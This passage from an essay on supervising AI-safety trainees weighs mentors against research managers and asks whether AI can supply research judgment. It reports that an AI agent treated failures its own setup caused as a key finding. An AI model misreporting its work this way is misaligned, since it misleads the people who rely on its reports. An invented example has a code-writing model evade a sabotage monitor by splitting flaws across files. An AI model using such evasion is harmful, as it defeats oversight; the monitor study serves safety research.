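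The other juniors may also be worse off. Xu and colleagues found that in hierarchical teams, people in leading roles published more papers and people in supporting roles published fewer. If one junior makes all the decisions, the other four may finish the project with good engineering skills but little practice at choosing what to do. Xu and colleagues suggest that a large team can give younger scientists leading roles by reorganising its tasks, without hiring or dismissing anyone. One trainee could take charge of the test tasks and another of the analysis, while the lead keeps a veto. The lead would then be closer to Gao's manager than to a technical lead, and would have to let the trainees make some decisions that the lead could have made better.

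## Research taste: what an intermediary can and cannot pass on

A team lead who lets trainees make some decisions accepts that a few will be worse so that the trainees can learn. They learn only if they find out which decisions were bad. A research manager or fellow trainee can help them decide more carefully, but spotting a bad decision usually takes research taste, which senior researchers have but many of their substitutes lack.

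### Four judgments

MATS uses "research taste" broadly to include skills from choosing hypotheses to presenting findings. Most of it consists of four judgments, each of which can turn out right or wrong.

| Judgment | How one could test it | When the answer arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | See whether other researchers use the answer | Months or years later |
| Predicting a result | Write down the expected result before running the experiment | Hours to weeks later |
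| Noticing that a result is wrong or important | Have someone else inspect the data | Within days if somebody looks, otherwise perhaps never |
| Deciding to stop | Compare the project with whatever replaced it | Months later, and only for the option taken |

In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Anthropic co-founder and interpretability researcher Chris Olah uses "taste" to mean roughly the ability to choose good problems. Neel Nanda uses it for any research decision without an obvious right answer, including which odd result to look into and which experiment would settle a question. Nanda's wider sense is more useful here because some of these judgments are quicker to learn than others. A researcher may be able to check a prediction about a graph the same day, but never learns how an abandoned project would have ended.

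Nanda also thinks that getting better at one of these judgments often helps with the others. If so, a trainee who practises predicting the results of small experiments with a manager may slowly get better at choosing projects too.

### Why taste takes so long to learn

Olah points out that testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on their taste each year. Even small ideas can take weeks to test. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used 35 ideas for new ways of prompting AI models, and expert researchers had spent an average of 103 hours testing each one. At that rate, a fellow working 40 hours a week could test about four ideas in ten weeks.

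Nanda compares learning research taste to training a neural network, which needs many varied examples before it gives good answers. A trainee gets these examples slowly through the trial and error of doing research, but can get them much faster from a mentor who explains what he or she would have done and why.

In one of Olah's exercises, a trainee lists research ideas, has a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and discusses the ones they disagree about. If each rating takes a minute, the mentor can rate 20 ideas in 20 minutes, while trying all 20 at 103 hours each would take about a year of full-time work. The ratings are less reliable than experiments, but the trainee gets far more of them in the same time.

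Nanda recommends something similar for ordinary meetings. Before asking whether to run experiment A or B, the trainee predicts what the mentor will answer and why. If the answer surprises them, the trainee paraphrases the mentor's reasoning until the mentor agrees the trainee has understood it.

A research manager can run both exercises without research taste. Holmes already helped trainees prepare for meetings with their mentors, and writing down a prediction would add a few minutes. A manager could also keep the predictions and ask six weeks later which ones had failed. But if a manager with no research experience does the rating, the trainee learns to predict that manager's ratings instead of an experienced researcher's.

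MATS's one figure for how much research taste trainees gain comes from the end of its winter 2023-24 round, when the average trainee reported an improvement of 1.35 points out of 10, according to Rocket and colleagues. Reported gains were larger for technical depth (1.53) and breadth of knowledge (1.93), and smaller for constructing a theory of change (1.25). On MATS's scale, a gain of 1.35 would take a trainee who started at 5 a little under halfway to 8, the level at which people can typically find a fruitful direction alone.

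These ratings are hard to interpret because trainees need research taste to judge their own. Nanda warns that people usually feel sure of their ideas long before their intuitions are correct, so some of the gain may just be confidence. The ratings could also understate the gain, because a trainee who watches a good mentor may realise that they never deserved a 5. MATS had no comparison group, and nearly every trainee had both a mentor and a research manager, so we can't tell from the figure who deserves the credit. Trainees can get better at reading graphs in ten weeks, but that is hardly enough time to find out whether they choose good projects.

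### What the laser builders could not write down

Slow feedback would matter less if experts could write down what they know. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who had been a chemist, argued that people know more than they can tell. A cyclist can't state the rule that keeps the bicycle upright, and reading the rule wouldn't teach anyone to ride. Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, and thought apprentices pick it up by working beside a master, including parts the master isn't aware of.

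In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied several British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser built by a Canadian defence laboratory. Nobody succeeded using only articles and other written instructions, or with help from a go-between who knew about the laser but had never built one. Everyone who succeeded had been in contact, often for a long time, with someone who already had a working laser, and some people failed even with that help.

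Part of the problem was that an electrical lead had to be short. At first the people with working lasers didn't know this mattered, so they couldn't have mentioned it even if asked for every important detail. A visitor who copied the whole layout would get a short lead without knowing why it helped.

Collins's go-betweens look a lot like research managers with no research experience. His results are more encouraging for the other substitutes, because the helper didn't need to have invented the laser or even be especially senior, as long as they had built one. An alumnus or team lead who has run similar experiments may pass on things that a manager can't.

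Alignment researchers can copy each other's work more easily than the laser builders could. A trainee can often download another team's code and data and reproduce the result within a day, but won't learn from them why the team chose one comparison and gave up on others. A lack of tacit knowledge is therefore probably less of an obstacle to running an alignment experiment than to building a laser, but it could still be a serious obstacle to deciding which experiment to run.

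The laser builders had the advantage of knowing when they had failed. An alignment experiment almost always produces a number, and a trainee can publish it without learning that it doesn't mean what they think it means. This makes contact with an experienced person more important than it was for the laser builders. However, Collins studied a single device and a handful of laboratories, and no one has done a similar study of alignment researchers.

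### One project, three decisions

In an invented example, a trainee wants to make it safer for companies to let AI models write software by having a second model, the monitor, read the code and flag anything that looks like sabotage. A manager could help the trainee judge the project by challenging its plan, theory of change and conclusions, as Holmes describes trying to do with trainees in *About my Job*.

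In week one, the trainee plans to compare five prompts for the monitor. They will have a model write 200 programs, each containing a security flaw from a well-known public list, and see which prompt catches the most flaws.

The manager asks whether the project will fit into ten weeks, who would use the answer, and what the trainee will do if all five prompts do equally well. The trainee hadn't considered a tie, and adds five more prompts to make one less likely. They also write a theory of change, in which a company adopts the best prompt and catches sabotage it would otherwise have missed. Writing this down exposes the assumption that real sabotage will resemble the flaws on the list. A grader with a rubric can give marks for stating the assumption, but needs to know the field to judge whether it invalidates the project.

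The mentor predicts the result in about a minute. The flaws are well known, so any recent model's training data will have covered them, and the model will catch nearly all of them with any sensible prompt. A saboteur would avoid them anyway. The mentor suggests using one prompt, telling the code-writing model which flaws the monitor caught, and letting it revise each program up to ten times.

By week five, the trainee has found that the monitor caught 180 of the 200 flaws before the revisions but only 80 afterwards, a drop in the catch rate from 90% to 40%.

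The manager asks whether the trainee has repeated the experiment, and the trainee has, with almost the same result. The experiment also has a clear measure, a fair comparison and enough examples, which are the criteria a rubric would include. The result looks alarming, and it would make a good paper.

The mentor asks to see one of the flaws that got through, tries to work out how an attacker would use it, and finds that no attacker could. The code-writing model had avoided detection by changing the flaw until it was harmless. The trainee then tests every program and finds that all 80 flaws the monitor caught can be exploited, but 84 of the 120 it missed cannot. The monitor therefore caught 80 of the 116 real flaws, or 69%.

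The manager needs no expertise to ask to see an example, and could add that request to the standard questions for every later trainee. But someone first had to know that this kind of experiment can go wrong in this way. Managers can pass on questions that experts have already thought of, and a good list of these would catch many errors, though it would do less well with kinds of error it doesn't cover.

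In week seven, the trainee has to decide whether to continue. At the start, the manager had sensibly asked what would make them stop, and the trainee had written that they would test four more models if the catch rate fell by at least 20 points. It has fallen by 21, so under that rule they continue. Someone grading the project against its plan would see that the trainee had met a measurable target.

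The mentor reads the 36 real flaws that the monitor missed and notices that 30 of them are split across two files, each of which looks harmless on its own. The trainee had noted this as a bug in the setup, because the monitor read only one file at a time. Without those 30, the monitor caught 80 of 86 real flaws, or 93%, slightly more than before the revisions. The code-writing model had learned only one trick that worked well in ten rounds of practice. The mentor recommends dropping the four extra models and spending the last three weeks on flaws split between files.

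A careful manager might have made some progress by asking what the missed flaws had in common. To recognize that the supposed bug was the main finding, they would also have needed to know how companies run their monitors and whether those monitors read code in pieces.

The mentor's help with the three decisions might take just 45 minutes in total, but in weeks five and seven it was useful only because the mentor looked at the programs. If the mentor had instead read a report that the catch rate had fallen by 50 points, they would have offered congratulations.

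### Which fears have evidence behind them

Delegation may lead trainees to choose safe projects that are easy to publish, as its critics fear, but nobody has compared the projects of trainees who had more and less senior guidance. Trainees do have an incentive to choose such projects. Rocket and colleagues found that over 60% still saw their publication record as an obstacle to an alignment career when the programme ended. A manager who tracks milestones has little reason to push them towards a riskier question, and the comparison of five prompts would have produced a paper on time. Mentors also want papers, though, so this pressure is not unique to managers.

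Another fear is that people will find errors later when supervision is delegated. This is also mostly conjecture, although it follows almost automatically if the mentor is the only one who can spot an error and sees the work less often. Students at Maryland lost time this way before Hicks and Foster introduced short group check-ins, but the cause was infrequent meetings, not delegation. Missed escalations can cancel the time that delegation saves, and they go unrecorded unless someone looks for them.

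The best-supported fear is that trainees will never see an expert think, though all the evidence is indirect. The laser builders needed contact with someone experienced, and undergraduates with no direct tie to a professor reported smaller benefits from research. Programmes can reduce this loss using little senior time. In Nanda's training phase, participants watch Nanda do research live, and an hour with 30 people watching takes two minutes of senior time per person. Watching probably replaces only part of what a mentor does, because a trainee who understands why Nanda abandoned an experiment may still not see that they should abandon their own.

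Managers may also mistake polished work for good work. MATS's grades for research plans barely correlated with mentors' ratings or later publications, so a well-written plan seems to be a poor guide to research ability even when alumni grade it. Trainees that winter also gave presentations, which the audience scored at a median of 86 out of 100, compared with 76 for the plans. The talks may have been better than the plans, or audiences may score confident speakers generously. Nobody has tested whether polish misleads managers more than it misleads researchers.

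### Doubts about senior taste

The case for keeping mentors involved assumes that their judgment is good. Wen and colleagues tested one part of that judgment, the ability to predict results, in 25 researchers. The researchers read summaries of two competing ideas from a published paper, such as two methods for getting a model to ignore its safety training, and predicted which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Five people with relevant backgrounds judged each of the 45 pairs, which covered areas including alignment, reasoning and AI agents.

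The majority was right about 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance. Combining the answers of the best person from each area gave only 60%, and that figure is inflated because Wen and colleagues picked those people by their scores on the same questions.

The researchers had little shared opinion to pass on, either. An individual's answer matched their group's majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if five people answered by tossing coins.

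This result is weaker evidence against mentors than it looks. With only 45 pairs, the majority's true success rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 63%. An AI system that Wen and colleagues built got 77% right on their full set of 1,585 pairs but 64% on these, so these pairs seem to have been harder than usual. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair and had no early results, and the least experienced had written only two papers. Most importantly, they had to predict which method would score higher, not notice that a score was meaningless, as the mentor did in week five.

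If the result does apply to mentors, it affects when a programme should use them. A mentor who reads a plan in week one may be worse at predicting what will work than either the mentor or the trainee believes, but still very good at seeing what is wrong with a graph. It might then be better to save some of the mentor's hours for after the first results, and to test two ideas quickly instead of debating which one to try.

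The researchers, though experts, were often misled when the idea with more complex mathematics was the one that didn't work. *Two rules for good research taste* advises against being drawn in by methods with attractive equations. A manager who can't follow the equations may be just as impressed by them, or may instead ask what they are for.

Some successful researchers wish they had listened to their mentors less. When Olah published the exercises, the AI researcher Christian Szegedy replied that most of his research mistakes had come from listening to criticism from mentors he respected, and that most of his best work had begun with ideas others called useless or uninteresting. Another researcher, Sergey Gorbunov, advised juniors to ignore established researchers altogether. Olah thought there was a lot of truth in Szegedy's reply but warned of survivorship bias, because people who ignored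 good advice and failed are less likely to be interviewed. Olah also suspected that many doctoral students would find it very hard to set their own agenda from the start.

Even good taste can be too uniform. Olah notes that people's taste depends heavily on their adviser and collaborators. He describes students who twist their interests into something the adviser will accept, which tends to produce compromises that nobody finds exciting.

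A programme can spread this uniformity through its choice of mentors. MATS considers what trusted experts think of each candidate mentor and their research agenda. This should keep out bad ideas, but it also favours ideas the experts already like. MATS was aware of the risk and wanted a varied set of agendas, partly because its cohort was large enough to change the field noticeably. Interpretability still accounted for 52% of the trainees' presentations in winter 2023-24, and MATS planned to reduce its share.

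Some distance from the mentor could therefore protect new ideas. A manager with no favourite agenda can ask a trainee to make the best case for an unpopular idea and suggest spending a week on it before asking the mentor. The most successful students of future prizewinners did leave their mentor's topic, but they had all trained under an outstanding scientist, so their success doesn't show that trainees can do without a mentor. To avoid uniform taste, a programme might do better to find a second senior researcher who disagrees with the first, though this would take more senior time.

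### Whether AI systems can supply the judgment

Wen and colleagues' system was right about 29 of the 45 pairs, seven more than the researchers' majority vote. It combined a search for related papers with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 trained on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons. Without this training, GPT-4.1 and other leading models of the time did no better than chance. The trained system also got 21 of 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas right, which is encouraging but could be luck in such a small sample. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes similar training for a small model, using 11,488 pairs of ideas.

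Such a system could help a trainee decide which of 20 ideas to try first, but it wouldn't teach them much. It gives an answer without reasons. When Wen and colleagues trained the model on its own written reasoning instead, its accuracy was only 48%, and they suspect the reasoning was unsound. A trainee who disagrees with a mentor's rating can ask why, which is the useful part of Olah's exercise.

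Newer general-purpose models do much more of the work of research but are still weak at judging it. Epoch AI, a research group, gives models tasks from its own work and grades the results by the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met that standard on any task in the November 2026 results. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, where 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the work. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and have trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would be a problem in a supervisor.

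A mistake in the previous month's tests looks very much like the trainee's in week five. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models it was testing could produce, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. Astra treated these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although its own setup had caused them.

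OpenAI's researchers describe similar limits, although their agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists research judgment and experiment planning among the agents' remaining weaknesses, and notes that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

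The limits may not last. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and one said their main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named, but one interviewee had no confidence that people would keep their lead for long.

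A trainee can already hand over much of the checking to AI agents. Once the mentor has asked whether the missed flaws still work, an agent could probably test all 120 in an afternoon. In week five, the trainee could also show an agent the raw programs and ask for reasons to doubt the 40% figure. The agent might well find the harmless flaws, but someone who can recognise a good objection would still have to read its answer.
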